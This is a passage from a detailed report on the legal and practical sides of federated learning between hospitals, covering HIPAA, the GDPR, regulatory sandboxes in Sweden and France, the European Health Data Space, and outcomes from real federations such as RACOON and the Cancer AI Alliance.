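| High | Low | Tests for memorisation and resistance to attack, and closely vetted administrators |
| Low | High | Review of suitability, bias and resistance to attack, with extra scrutiny of key users |
| Low | Low | Fast-track review |

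Every project also limits users to the access their roles require. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine encrypted updates without decrypting them. In NVIDIA's benchmark, it increased training time by 20 per cent and made messages about 15 times as large. Encryption does not stop the finished model from memorising patient data, so the framework suggests considering differential privacy as well. It recommends choosing $\varepsilon$ by trying different values on similar, less sensitive data and using the lowest one that still gives an acceptable model.

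In the paper's example, several centres train a decision-tree model on de-identified clinical data for research only, and the project qualifies for fast-track review. If they add genomic data, the data may become high-risk and the centres must test for memorisation and attacks. If they instead build a language model for clinical decisions from health records and genomic data, both ratings are high and the strictest requirements apply.

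The lupus study by Faes and colleagues showed that a simple model can still leak a lot. Under the framework, that project would probably count as high data risk and low model risk, so it would need attack tests but not encryption or noise. If an attack succeeded, the project would have to strengthen its protection. The framework's creators call it an illustrative guide and have not validated it. Two of them work for NVIDIA, whose FLARE software is the framework's example.

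The framework also identifies a boundary outside HIPAA, set by a Justice Department programme that restricts access to bulk sensitive data, including human genomic data, by people and organisations connected with designated "countries of concern". A member of a federation could recover some of this data from a model that has memorised it. A federation that uses genomic data therefore has to check who can use the model, including where they live and who employs them.

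### Changes to the federal rules and stricter state laws

In November 2026, HHS issued a final rule amending the Privacy Rule, almost six years after proposing it, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists the main changes as a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps, and disclosures to social services. The rule is also meant to support care coordination, which counts as part of health care operations. Federations that rely on the operations route should therefore check the amended wording, because the definitions above come from earlier editions.

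HHS has removed the final version of its proposed changes to the Security Rule from its current regulatory agenda, and the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) reports a delay until July 2027 or later. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" but does not name any, and the association, which represents makers of health-record software, objects to this vagueness. Until HHS finishes the changes, the existing rule requires covered entities and business associates to assess the risks to electronic patient information thoroughly. If model updates contain such information, the assessment has to include the aggregation server.

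HIPAA generally leaves stricter state privacy protections in force. Morgan Lewis warns that state privacy laws may also apply where HIPAA does not, and that some states restrict the use of consumer health data. A model update that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard may therefore still need to be checked under state law. A federation with sites in several states has to do this for each state, even if all the sites belong to one affiliated covered entity.

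## How the GDPR draws the boundaries in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns responsibility to whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Common ownership does not determine who that is, so three hospital companies with one parent cannot choose to count as a single entity, although HIPAA allows this. The GDPR also covers every sector, so the same rules apply to a hospital's patient records, a school's registers and a factory's staff files.

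### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Someone is identifiable if a party could single them out by means it is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Processing covers almost anything an organisation does with such data, including training a model on it and disclosing it. The regulation then distinguishes three roles:

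- A controller decides the purposes and means of the processing.
- Joint controllers decide these together. They must agree who carries out which duties, and a patient can exercise their rights against any of them.
- A processor handles personal data for a controller, on its instructions and under a contract. A processor that starts to decide the purposes itself becomes a controller.

Companies in the same group remain separate controllers if each decides about its own data. According to the GDPR's preamble, they may have a legitimate interest in passing data within the group for internal administration, but the stricter rules on health data still apply. The group can, however, appoint a single data protection officer, and regulators use the whole group's turnover to calculate the maximum fine.

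A party can be a joint controller without seeing the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this in 2018 in a case about a religious community whose members took notes on the people they visited. A university that designs a federated study and chooses its variables could therefore share responsibility for the data processing inside each hospital, even if it receives no records or model updates. In 2019 the court added that joint responsibility covers only the operations a party helps to decide.

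If the fictional nine-site federation were in Europe, its members would probably have these roles:

| Party | Probable role |
|---|---|
| System A, with its five hospitals and research office | One controller, joint with the other members for the shared training |
| B1, B2 and B3 | Three controllers, joint with the other members for the shared training |
| System B's parent, running machines on the hospitals' instructions | Processor |
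| System B's parent, if it decides that the hospitals will train a model | Joint controller |
| Municipal clinic | Depends on national law |
| Outside company that averages the updates | Processor if the updates are personal data, controller if it also uses them for its own products |

Hospital A1 can send an update to system A's research office without disclosing it to another controller, though the office still needs a lawful purpose and a reason for access. If B1 sends B2 an update that counts as personal data, one controller is disclosing data to another. If the update is not personal data, the outside company may have no role under the GDPR, but the hospitals remain controllers for the local training because it uses patient records.

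### City departments and Swedish boards

National law can name the controller when it sets an authority's tasks, so who the controller is for a city department's data differs between countries. A Swedish municipality is one legal entity, but its political boards, such as the education board and the social welfare board, are separate public authorities. Each board is normally the controller for its own work, and Sweden's Patient Data Act makes this explicit for authorities that provide health care.

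Sweden's Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act restricts what these boards can disclose to other authorities as well as to the public, and it can also restrict disclosure between independent branches of a single board. If a Swedish city wanted to combine its clinic's diagnoses with a school's attendance records, it would need a legal ground for the clinic to reveal even which pupils were its patients. Merging the two boards would make them one authority, but secrecy might still apply between health care and education.

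Dutch municipalities also have several controllers, since the municipal executive, the mayor and the council are each responsible for their own tasks. In France, the municipality is usually the controller for its departments, but its social welfare centre is a separate legal entity. A designer who puts "the city" in one cluster therefore has to check which body can sign for each department.

### Whether an update or a model is personal data

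The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed finished models in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract information about people in the training data directly from the model or obtain it, even by accident, by querying the model. The EDPB therefore rejected any general exemption based on the argument, made by Hamburg's regulator earlier that year, that a large language model does not store personal data.

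An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to consider everyone who might reasonably try to extract personal data from it, including people who should not have the model. A developer that claims anonymity must be able to document it. The EDPB mentions limits on the training data, techniques against memorisation, differential privacy and tests against known attacks, such as membership inference and reconstruction. A European hospital that has not tested such attacks will struggle to show that its model is anonymous, whereas HIPAA's safe harbor can leave a hospital better off if it never tests them on its own updates.

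In a June 2025 report, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2025), and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, applied this reasoning to updates. They say the controller must determine, when it designs the system, whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the parties exchange or from the resulting model. If personal data could be reconstructed, both authorities also want the people concerned to learn of that risk.

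Three months later, the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU authority that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code and keeping the key. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told the authors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

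The court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people it concerns. But the party that collects the data has the duty to inform people about recipients, and the court assessed that duty from the collecting party's position. The SRB could identify the people, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

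The judgment suggests that an update in federated learning can have a different status for each party that holds it. The table assumes that an attacker with suitable background knowledge could learn something about a patient from B1's update.

| Who holds the update | What they can compare it with | Probable status for them |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Its own patient records | Personal data |
| B2, which shares some patients with B1 | Records of some of the same people | Personal data |
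| Outside company, unmasked update | The model and the other members' updates | Depends on whether an attack works without patient records |
| Outside company, masked update | Other masked numbers | Probably not personal data, as long as nobody gives it the keys |

The comparison is limited because each comment that Deloitte received came from one person, whereas a model update normally combines information from many patients' records. No court has decided a case about such an update. The judgment also concerned the duty to inform, and left open whether other duties are assessed from the sender's position or the recipient's. A hospital that relies on the recipient being unable to identify the patients has to make sure that this remains true.

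### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. An aggregator could then have argued more confidently that the GDPR did not apply to it.

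The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they argued that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the Commission decide later, by implementing act, when coded data stops being personal.

National governments agreed with them on the definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it keeps the existing wording and adds provisions on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes, as the SRB did. An earlier Council working paper explained the planned new article, which would move part of the test for identifiability from the preamble into the binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion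 on when coding prevents others from identifying people. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph about passing coded data on to others. A federation would need an answer on that point, because an aggregator that cannot identify anyone may send its results to a hospital that can.

Supporters of the Commission's version think this is too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised a compromise text from before the summer for moving much of the reform into the preamble and EDPB guidance, which help interpret the law but do not bind in the same way as an article. It also objected to giving the EDPB more power.

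None of this is law as of December 2026. Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. Until they agree on one, federations have to work with the current definition and the court's interpretation of it.

### The legal basis for using health data

A controller needs a legal basis from Article 6 of the GDPR for any use of personal data. To process health data, it also needs an exception from Article 9, which otherwise prohibits such processing. Public hospitals usually rely on a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in EU or national law. For health data, they can use the exceptions for providing care, public health or scientific research, each of which depends on further legal safeguards.

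Hospitals can ask for explicit consent, but patients may not feel free to refuse a hospital they depend on, and each can withdraw consent at any time. Private hospitals can rely on legitimate interests under Article 6, though they still need an exception under Article 9. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official tasks. The governments' position on the Digital Omnibus would confirm legitimate interests as a basis for training AI, which would help a private hospital chain more than a public one.

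Even when the law clearly allows a hospital to train a model on its own patient data, it may be unclear whether the hospital can share the resulting update. For example, Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse their own patient data for quality assurance and research, but generally does not give them a legal basis for passing that data to third parties.

### Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital

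Two Swedish care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, ran into this problem when they wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In the autumn of 2022 they took the plan to the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, with support from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. IMY chose the project for its first regulatory sandbox, in which it advises on a real plan through a series of workshops and then publishes its reasoning. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* describes the learning as mutual, since the regulator also learns how the technology works.

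IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) describes how two healthcare providers agreed on the model, on variables such as age, sex and length of stay, and on the number of training passes. A central server would combine their parameters. The providers tested the setup without real patient data.

IMY answered three questions.

Each provider could probably train a model on its own patients' data. Swedish law allows providers to use patient data to develop and secure the quality of their work, and predicting readmissions fits that wording. There was some doubt because lawmakers had explained the rule in the mid-1990s with examples such as infections and repeat operations, and had not mentioned AI. IMY thought the explanation reflected its time and favoured an interpretation that can change with technology. It consulted the National Board of Health and Welfare, which took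 a similar view. Under the GDPR, the training could rest on a task in the public interest and on the exception for health care, because staff have a legal duty of secrecy.

IMY concluded that the two providers could count as disclosing patient data to each other, because disclosure could not be ruled out. The model's parameters might retain details of the patients, and both providers would hold the finished model as well as their own training data. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. In its English summary, IMY calls such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome".

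IMY did not decide whether that disclosure had a legal basis. The permission for quality work covers a provider's own activities. One could argue that Halland needs Sahlgrenska's data to improve its own care, but IMY was unsure whether the law allows disclosure on that ground. Public authorities must give each other information on request unless it is secret, and patient data is generally secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to secrecy could apply.

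The second answer was decisive, and it depends partly on there being only two providers. In the attack that IMY describes, one provider works out which patients probably shaped the model, then removes its own patients from that list. Anyone left must be the other provider's patient. With nine providers, the attacker would not know which of the other eight had treated the person. Secure aggregation would not have prevented the attack, which uses only the finished model.

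The evidence for the attacks is uneven. In membership inference, the attacker trains a second model to recognise how the shared model responds to patients in its training data. Researchers have shown that this works on some models. In model inversion, as IMY describes it, the attacker changes a made-up patient's details until the predicted risk of readmission is close to 100 per cent, then concludes that this patient was probably in the training data. A high prediction alone is weak evidence of that, because a good model should give a high risk to any very sick patient, including those it has never seen.

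Another regulator might also have been slower to find that identification was reasonably likely. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice said that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. Two weeks of a specialist's time is not much for a hospital, but an attack by one Swedish provider on another would probably be illegal. IMY's approach is closer to a later opinion in which the EDPB expects developers to test for such attacks. IMY warned against extending its conclusion to all federated learning and suggested lowering the risk with simpler models, less training and differential privacy.

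IMY also did not decide who was the controller for the central server. The two providers chose the model, the variables and the length of training together, which suggests joint control. IMY did not examine whether one provider could lawfully process data from the other, or what patients would have to be told.

### From the Swedish case to LeakPro

IMY had reasoned about what an attacker could do in principle, since the providers had not trained on real patient data. LeakPro, a project that followed the sandbox, built open-source software to measure this by running known attacks against trained models, federated learning and synthetic data. A hospital can use it to attack its own model before sharing it. AI Sweden presents LeakPro as one of several solutions for sharing data between regions while keeping patients' confidentiality.

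Such a test can replace "cannot be ruled out" with a number, for instance the share of training patients an attacker identifies at a given rate of false alarms. A high number gives the provider good reason to treat the model as personal data. A low number is less conclusive because a better attack may appear later. The law also sets no figure below which a risk is insignificant, so the provider has to defend its own threshold, much as a HIPAA expert has to defend calling a risk "very small".

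### Lille University Hospital and Inria

France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted a hospital federation project into its sandbox. Lille University Hospital and the Magnet team at Inria, the national computing research institute, wanted to use federated learning for clinical studies. According to ActuIA, the CNIL received 60 applications, interviewed seven projects and gave four of them enhanced support. It judged projects on their relevance to data protection, their innovation, the applicants' commitment and the benefit to the public.

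Unlike the Swedish project, the Lille project started with health data warehouses, which are databases that hospitals build to keep records for many future studies. CNIL's *Digital health and EdTech* (2023) describes the project as federated learning between several of these warehouses. French law treats building a warehouse and running a study on it as two separate processing operations, each with its own legal regime. The organisation that keeps the warehouse may run the study itself, or another organisation may run it.

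In a federation of warehouses, therefore, each hospital must have built its warehouse lawfully, and the study that trains the model needs its own legal justification at every site. If four hospitals with approved warehouses want to predict readmissions, the approvals allow them to hold the data, but the study still needs a controller, a purpose and the right formalities. In Sweden, by contrast, the providers asked whether their ordinary permission to improve care could cover the whole project.

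The CNIL published its recommendations from the project in July 2023 for other health organisations. Neither sandbox suspended the law. Taking part gives a hospital a better-informed opinion on its plan but does not authorise the hospital to carry it out. ActuIA reports that the CNIL did not offer to lift any GDPR obligations, and IMY says that regulators with sandboxes generally make clear they do not intend to use their corrective powers while giving this kind of advice.

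### Impact assessments and erasure

Before processing health data on a large scale, a controller must assess the impact on the people concerned. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Controllers can prepare one assessment for a set of similar operations, so the members of a federation could share most of the work. Each member would still have to add its own circumstances, such as having few patients or having the same patients as a neighbouring institution. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before processing starts.

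Federated learning can help with proportionality because the hospitals move less data than they would by pooling records. The AEPD and the EDPS make this point but add that the method does not reduce the amount of data each site uses locally. They also note that federated learning prevents anyone from comparing all the records in one place, so the members need other ways to check data quality and look for bias.

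A patient may later ask a hospital to erase their data. The right has exceptions, including for tasks in the public interest and for research that erasure would seriously impair, so a public hospital can often refuse. If no exception applies, the hospital can easily delete the record, but the shared model may still contain traces of it. Whether the hospital must also change the model depends on whether the model is personal data.

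The surest way to remove a patient's influence from a model is to retrain it without their data, which requires every site to cooperate. Retraining can also expose the patient. Comparing a hospital's average length of stay before and after one admission can reveal how long that patient stayed, and comparing the old and new models can reveal the same about a patient who asked for erasure. Adding noise or handling several erasures in one retraining would hide this better.

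In *Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB says that if a model was trained unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to erase the training data or, if lesser measures do not suffice, the model itself. It also expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to make reasonable checks on how the developer trained it. One hospital without a valid legal basis could therefore put the shared model at risk for all nine sites. Members have good reason to ask to see one another's approvals before the first round, and to keep enough records to retrain the model without one member's data.

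### Sending updates abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A transfer takes place when one controller or processor sends personal data to another in such a country or lets it access the data from there. If model updates contain personal data, sending them to a server in Singapore is a transfer. Sending the shared model from an aggregator in Europe to a hospital in Boston is also a transfer if the model contains personal data. European hospitals may overlook this second transfer because they send their own updates only to the aggregator in Europe.

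Ownership is again a poor guide to where the boundary lies. Under EDPB guidance, two companies in the same group can be exporter and importer. If a European hospital's employee opens the data on a work trip abroad, the hospital has not made a transfer, because the employee is part of the same controller. The hospital must still keep the data secure.

The simplest ground for a transfer is a decision by the European Commission that the receiving country protects data adequately. The United Kingdom has such a decision. For the United States, the Commission's 2023 decision covers only organisations that join the Data Privacy Framework, and many non-profit hospitals cannot join because the agency that enforces it has no authority over them. Those hospitals would usually have to sign standard contractual clauses. The European exporter must then check whether the receiving country's laws, especially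 those on government access, undermine the contract's protections.

Secure aggregation may help with that check. In its recommendations on transfers, the EDPB accepts splitting data between parties in different countries as an effective safeguard, provided that no party can read its part alone and the countries' authorities do not work together to combine the parts. Masked updates follow a similar principle, and would protect an update on a foreign server but not the shared model, which every member must be able to read.

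After *EDPS v SRB*, an exporter could argue that masked updates are not personal data for the foreign server and so fall outside the transfer rules. The judgment did not decide this. Signing the standard contractual clauses anyway is more cautious, and takes little work compared with rebuilding a model.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, creates another route to health data and could supply the legal basis that the Swedish providers lacked. Its rules on secondary use, such as research, policymaking and training algorithms, apply from March 2029 to most kinds of data and from March 2031 to some others, including genetic data.

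Hospitals and other holders will have to make their data available through a national health data access body. A researcher who wants to use it applies to that body for a permit. The data then goes into a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where the researcher can analyse it but cannot simply copy it. The environment must:

- admit only the people whom the permit names, each with their own login
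- show them only the data that the permit covers
- keep a log of what they do for at least a year
- let them download only non-personal data, which the access body has to check.

The regulation also assigns the GDPR roles. The hospital is the controller for handing over the data, and the permit holder is the controller for the analysis. The access body is a controller for its own tasks but acts as the permit holder's processor when it runs the environment.

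Federated training fits awkwardly with the last item on the list, because in every round the model has to enter each environment and an update has to leave it. If each environment takes one working day to check its update, 100 rounds will take at least 100 working days, or about five months, because each round needs the results of the one before. If the access body regards an update as personal data, as IMY thought possible, the researcher cannot download it.

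Finland is currently kept out of decentralised analysis, according to Fröhlich, Funck Hansen and colleagues (2025), because its law requires secondary use of health data to take place in secure environments that do not let results or model parameters enter or leave automatically. Their paper, *Reality Check*, argues that Europe's environments will have to allow federated learning if the Health Data Space is to achieve its aims. Three of the ten authors work for Novartis or Johnson & Johnson, which would benefit from easier access, but the Finnish obstacle is a fact about how the environments operate.

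The problem has several possible solutions. Access bodies could approve the training code and the form of the updates beforehand, then let software check each round's updates against fixed limits on size and noise. Researchers could train for longer in each environment and exchange fewer updates, though the model would lose some accuracy when the sites' data differ. Two environments could also exchange updates directly, without any researcher downloading them. It is unsettled whether this exchange would count as a download, but the Commission could clarify that in the technical requirements it must adopt by March 2027.

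Hospitals that want to train models together before 2029 can do so under their own agreements, which the regulation leaves in place, but they have to satisfy the GDPR and national law separately in each country. Fröhlich and colleagues estimate that meeting all the legal and ethical requirements for a joint project can easily take one to two years, and that the difficulties multiply with each additional partner and jurisdiction.

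## What working federations show about trust and benefit

Organisations that train a model together rely mainly on contracts and on one coordinator they all trust. This is the main finding on trust from interviews that Kuo and colleagues held between May and September 2025 with 21 people who had first-hand knowledge of cross-silo projects. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Ten interviewees worked for organisations that supply software or other infrastructure, seven were researchers, and four represented organisations that own data. Eleven discussed systems already in use, and the other ten had only worked on systems that were not yet in use.

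Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and from healthcare and finance. The sample is also skewed towards people who believe in federated learning enough to work on it, and nearly half of them worked for platforms that want more organisations to adopt it. The study did not include hospitals that refused to join a federation. It can therefore help explain how existing federations stay together, but it can't show how many attempts failed. One researcher did describe a finance project that failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did.

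### What a contract adds

The contracts in the study specify the training procedure, the data that members should supply, who may use the model and what happens to a member that breaks the terms. Kuo and colleagues point out that these contracts give members a legal means of retaliation but no extra defence against an attack.

How well a penalty deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company that runs an aggregator could earn €100,000 by working out a hospital's average length of stay and selling it, and the contract sets a penalty of €1 million. If the hospital has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected penalty is €500,000, which is more than the company would earn. At 5 per cent, the expected penalty falls to €50,000, and cheating becomes profitable. An administrator who reads an update on a server may leave little evidence, so the lower chance is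 more realistic for an honest-but-curious aggregator.

Secure aggregation prevents anyone from reading an individual update, but it offers no remedy if a member publishes the shared model or supplies worthless data. A contract covers both cases. Neither secure aggregation nor a contract stops an intruder with a stolen password, although a contract can settle who pays for the damage.

Some federations choose not to use privacy-enhancing technologies. One healthcare platform was not using them because its collaborations did not require them. An interviewee from the platform said that it reassures clients by telling them that no data leaves the site, and by pointing to its accreditations and its specialist in governance and regulation. Other interviewees were working on encryption and differential privacy. These decisions reflect how much the partners trust one another, but they do not establish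 how much a model update reveals about the data.

### One coordinator for everyone

Every deployment in the study had one trusted coordinator that brought in members, arranged contracts, combined the updates and monitored the system. The coordinator was usually the member that led the consortium, and sometimes a platform company shared the work. Kuo and colleagues warn that the coordinator can become a single point of failure or slow the network's growth.

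An interviewee from a financial organisation found that outside partners did not want to talk to one another at all and dealt only with the interviewee's organisation. Their example shows that a federation can work with very little trust between its members. It also contradicts an assumption behind organisational clusters, that members of a group trust each other more than they trust a distant centre. These partners had no common owner, however, so hospitals in one system might behave differently.

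Members do not have equal influence. An interviewee from another healthcare platform described an "inner circle" that leads a larger consortium and an outer circle that is happy to take part because it sees the benefits. According to Kuo and colleagues, the inner circle typically consists of the organisations with the most technical skill or the largest investment. In the fictional nine-site federation, systems A and B would probably set the rules and the municipal clinic would accept them. The clinic also has the most to lose from a weak privacy rule, because it has no neighbours whose updates could mask its own, yet it might have the least say in setting that rule.

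### How far hospital federations have got

Two older studies shaped much of what people expect from hospital federations. In EXAM (2021), 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Its average AUC was 16 per cent higher than that of models trained at single sites. The Federated Tumor Segmentation project, or FeTS (2022), involved 71 sites on six continents. Its model was 33 per cent better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of a brain tumour that surgeons can target. The FeTS comparison measures the benefit of training on far more scans, regardless of how the sites combine them. Neither study compared regional aggregators with a single central one.

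The more recent federations have reached different stages.

| Federation | Members | Latest reported stage | Aggregation or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON, Germany | 38 university hospitals, of which six trained together | Models trained on patients' scans | One central server |
| Cancer AI Alliance, United States | Four cancer centres | Eight pilot projects | A central component of the alliance's platform |
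| National Cancer Institute network, United States | Four centres with funding in 2026 | Early projects | The institute built the network |
| DataTools4Heart, Europe | Seven hospitals | Tests with real patient data | A University of Barcelona professor coordinates the project |
| Utrecht and Heidelberg | Two centres | Models trained on children's scans | A server at Utrecht |

This list should not include feasibility studies such as the work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on producing synthetic CT images for radiotherapy, which idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026) describes.

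The Cancer AI Alliance consists of Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, which together hold de-identified data on more than a million patients. Seven technology organisations support the alliance, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Dana-Farber credits the platform to a unified technical, legal and governance structure, which fits what interviewees told Kuo and colleagues.

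Fred Hutch (2026) describes one of the pilots, which aims to predict which patients with cancer in their bones need early radiation. Clemens Grassberger and his team first try models on Fred Hutch's own data. They then send the chosen model to the other centres, and each trains it on data from about 70 per cent of its patients and keeps the rest for testing. A central location merges the results. In March 2026 Grassberger hoped to have a model running within months, but he was cautious because he had seen many approaches fail in the previous 15 years.

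The alliance has already used data from all four centres to produce a survival curve for lung cancer patients. This shows that the platform can run a joint analysis, which is easier than training a model over many rounds. The pilots will have to test whether a jointly trained model predicts better than each centre's own model.

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, started smaller, with a pilot between one centre in Oregon and one in Philadelphia, according to NCI's *Federated Learning*. In 2025 it tested the connection with three more centres, two of which are among the four it funds in 2026. To match patients to clinical trials, each of the four centres adapts MedGemma, a medical language model, to its own patients by training a small set of added parameters, which the centres then combine. The network has been developing its membership agreements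 alongside the technology, and it connected centres before finishing its bylaws, which are still in progress.

DataTools4Heart began testing on real patient data in September 2026, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*. Its seven hospitals are in seven countries, including the United Kingdom, and their records differ in language, format and coding. The team has changed its software to catch inconsistencies earlier and is comparing ways to handle missing data. This phase tests whether the platform can work with real records, and accuracy will depend on that.

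Firewalls can change a federation's trust boundary. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes how centres in Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a model to outline organs in children who need radiotherapy. The server and one client were in Utrecht's network, and the other client was in the German Cancer Research Center's network in Heidelberg. Firewalls blocked direct communication between the two networks, so Heidelberg uploaded its model to SURFdrive, a cloud storage service, and a program in Utrecht fetched it and passed it to the server. The shared model went back to Heidelberg the same way.

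Heidelberg thus also had to rely on a storage provider in each round. Utrecht hosted the server, so it could see Heidelberg's model before averaging. Secure aggregation would have changed little with only two members.

### What German hospitals gained

RACOON offers the most detailed results. It equipped radiology departments at all 38 German university hospitals with the same basic hardware and software. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes these local nodes and a secure central cloud where members can also pool datasets, so the network supports both federated and centralised learning.

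In *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) connected six of the hospitals to a central server and trained a model to outline three kinds of abnormality on lung scans. The server averaged the six models after every pass of local training, for 1,000 rounds in total, and gave each hospital the same weight. If a health data access body took one working day to check each round, as in the earlier European Health Data Space example, this training would take about four years.

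The team compared the shared model with each hospital's own model and with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. An ensemble is much easier to set up because hospitals exchange finished models only once. Both the shared model and the ensemble did better than the hospitals' own models, and the shared model usually did better than the ensemble. Hospitals got the best results when they combined the shared model with their own.

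For three of the hospitals, the researchers also tested what happens if one stays out of training and receives the model the other two produce. The table gives the Dice score, one of four measures the researchers treated as equally important. It is 1 if the model's outline matches the radiologist's exactly and 0 if they do not overlap.

| What the hospital does | Dice score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
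| Trains with the others, then combines the shared model with its own | 0.47 | 0.43–0.52 |
| Stays out, then combines the others' model with its own | 0.46 | 0.41–0.50 |
| Stays out and uses the others' model alone | 0.42 | 0.37–0.46 |

A hospital that stayed out of the federation lost almost nothing, provided it had its own model and the others gave it the shared one. On two other measures, it did slightly better than a hospital that took part. These differences are well within the margin of error, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from receiving the shared model, and that contributing to it mainly helped the others.

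That gives hospitals a reason to wait for others to do the work. A federation can respond by giving the model only to members that contribute, a term that contracts usually cover. An owner of several hospitals can simply tell them all to take part.

RACOON's contracts also classify shared models as data that does not relate to patients. Members need an agreed position on this, but a contract does not bind a regulator. The Swedish authority, for example, concluded that a model shared between two care providers might disclose patient data.

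### Two cancer registries

The Danish and Norwegian cancer data offer a check on the claim that more data makes a better model. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues predicted which patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They converted both countries' registry data to a common format and trained a logistic regression, which has relatively few parameters. The table gives each model's AUC, with the uncertainty in brackets.

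| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) | 0.014 |
| Danish data only | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) | 0.015 |
| Norwegian data only | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) | 0.018 |

Denmark gained nothing from the federated model, because its own model was just as accurate in both countries. For Norwegian patients, the federated model scored 0.011 lower than Norway's own, a small difference compared with the uncertainty. The only visible improvement was over the Norwegian model on Danish patients, from 0.784 to 0.805.

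Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improves generalisability, meaning that a model works about equally well in different places. They measure this by the gap between a model's scores in the two countries, and the federated model's gap is only 0.001 smaller than the Danish model's. A small gap is also weak evidence of quality, since a model that scored 0.70 in both countries would have no gap.

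On a second measure, which puts more weight on finding the relatively few patients who die, the federated model's gap was clearly smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.24 for the Danish model and 0.40 for the Norwegian one. But on this measure too, each country's own model scored highest for its own patients.

A likely explanation is that each registry already had enough patients to fit such a simple model. The uncertainty is smaller for the Danish patients, which suggests there were more of them. If Denmark also had more patients in the training data, and the average weighted each country by its number of patients, the shared model would resemble the Danish one, which is consistent with the results.

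The registries might still benefit from a joint model if the cancer were rarer or the model more complex. A country without a good registry might also benefit, since it could use a model that works in two others. The experiment does not test trust between the countries, because the researchers ran the whole federation on a local network segment. They also name the lack of validation on outside data as a key limitation. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns more generally that federated learning can make accuracy unexpectedly uneven. Members therefore have good reason to compare the shared model with their own, on their own patients, before they adopt it.

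### What it costs to keep a federation running

Most of the cost is for people and infrastructure. MSK puts the Cancer AI Alliance's funding at $40 million across four centres, and the platform took a year to build. The money also supports later projects, and the alliance plans dozens of models and more members, so the cost per model should fall.

A health-record network in the Nordic and Baltic countries had much less to spend. *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) describes six sites in five countries. Only two were hospital sites, and the others were a vendor of record software, a health technology business and universities with close ties to hospitals. The members act as joint controllers under the GDPR, and each obtains the permits its own country requires.

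The network tested its system on public medical text before using any patient records. The model had to find mentions of diseases, and its F1 score was 0.97 with two sites and 0.96 with four or six. It stayed at 0.97 when one of two sites held 90 per cent of the data. A simulation on centralised equipment scored equally well, so the connections between the sites worked. But every site could have downloaded the text itself, so the test does not show what a hospital would gain from another hospital's records.

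Each site needed at least one graphics processor and somebody who thoroughly understood the code in every training job. Not every site had that expertise. The team also spent a lot of time on firewalls and other connection problems. Chomutare and colleagues write that the consortium's money is "not nearly enough" for the range of experts it needs in each country. They expect smaller institutions to find such a network hardest to join.

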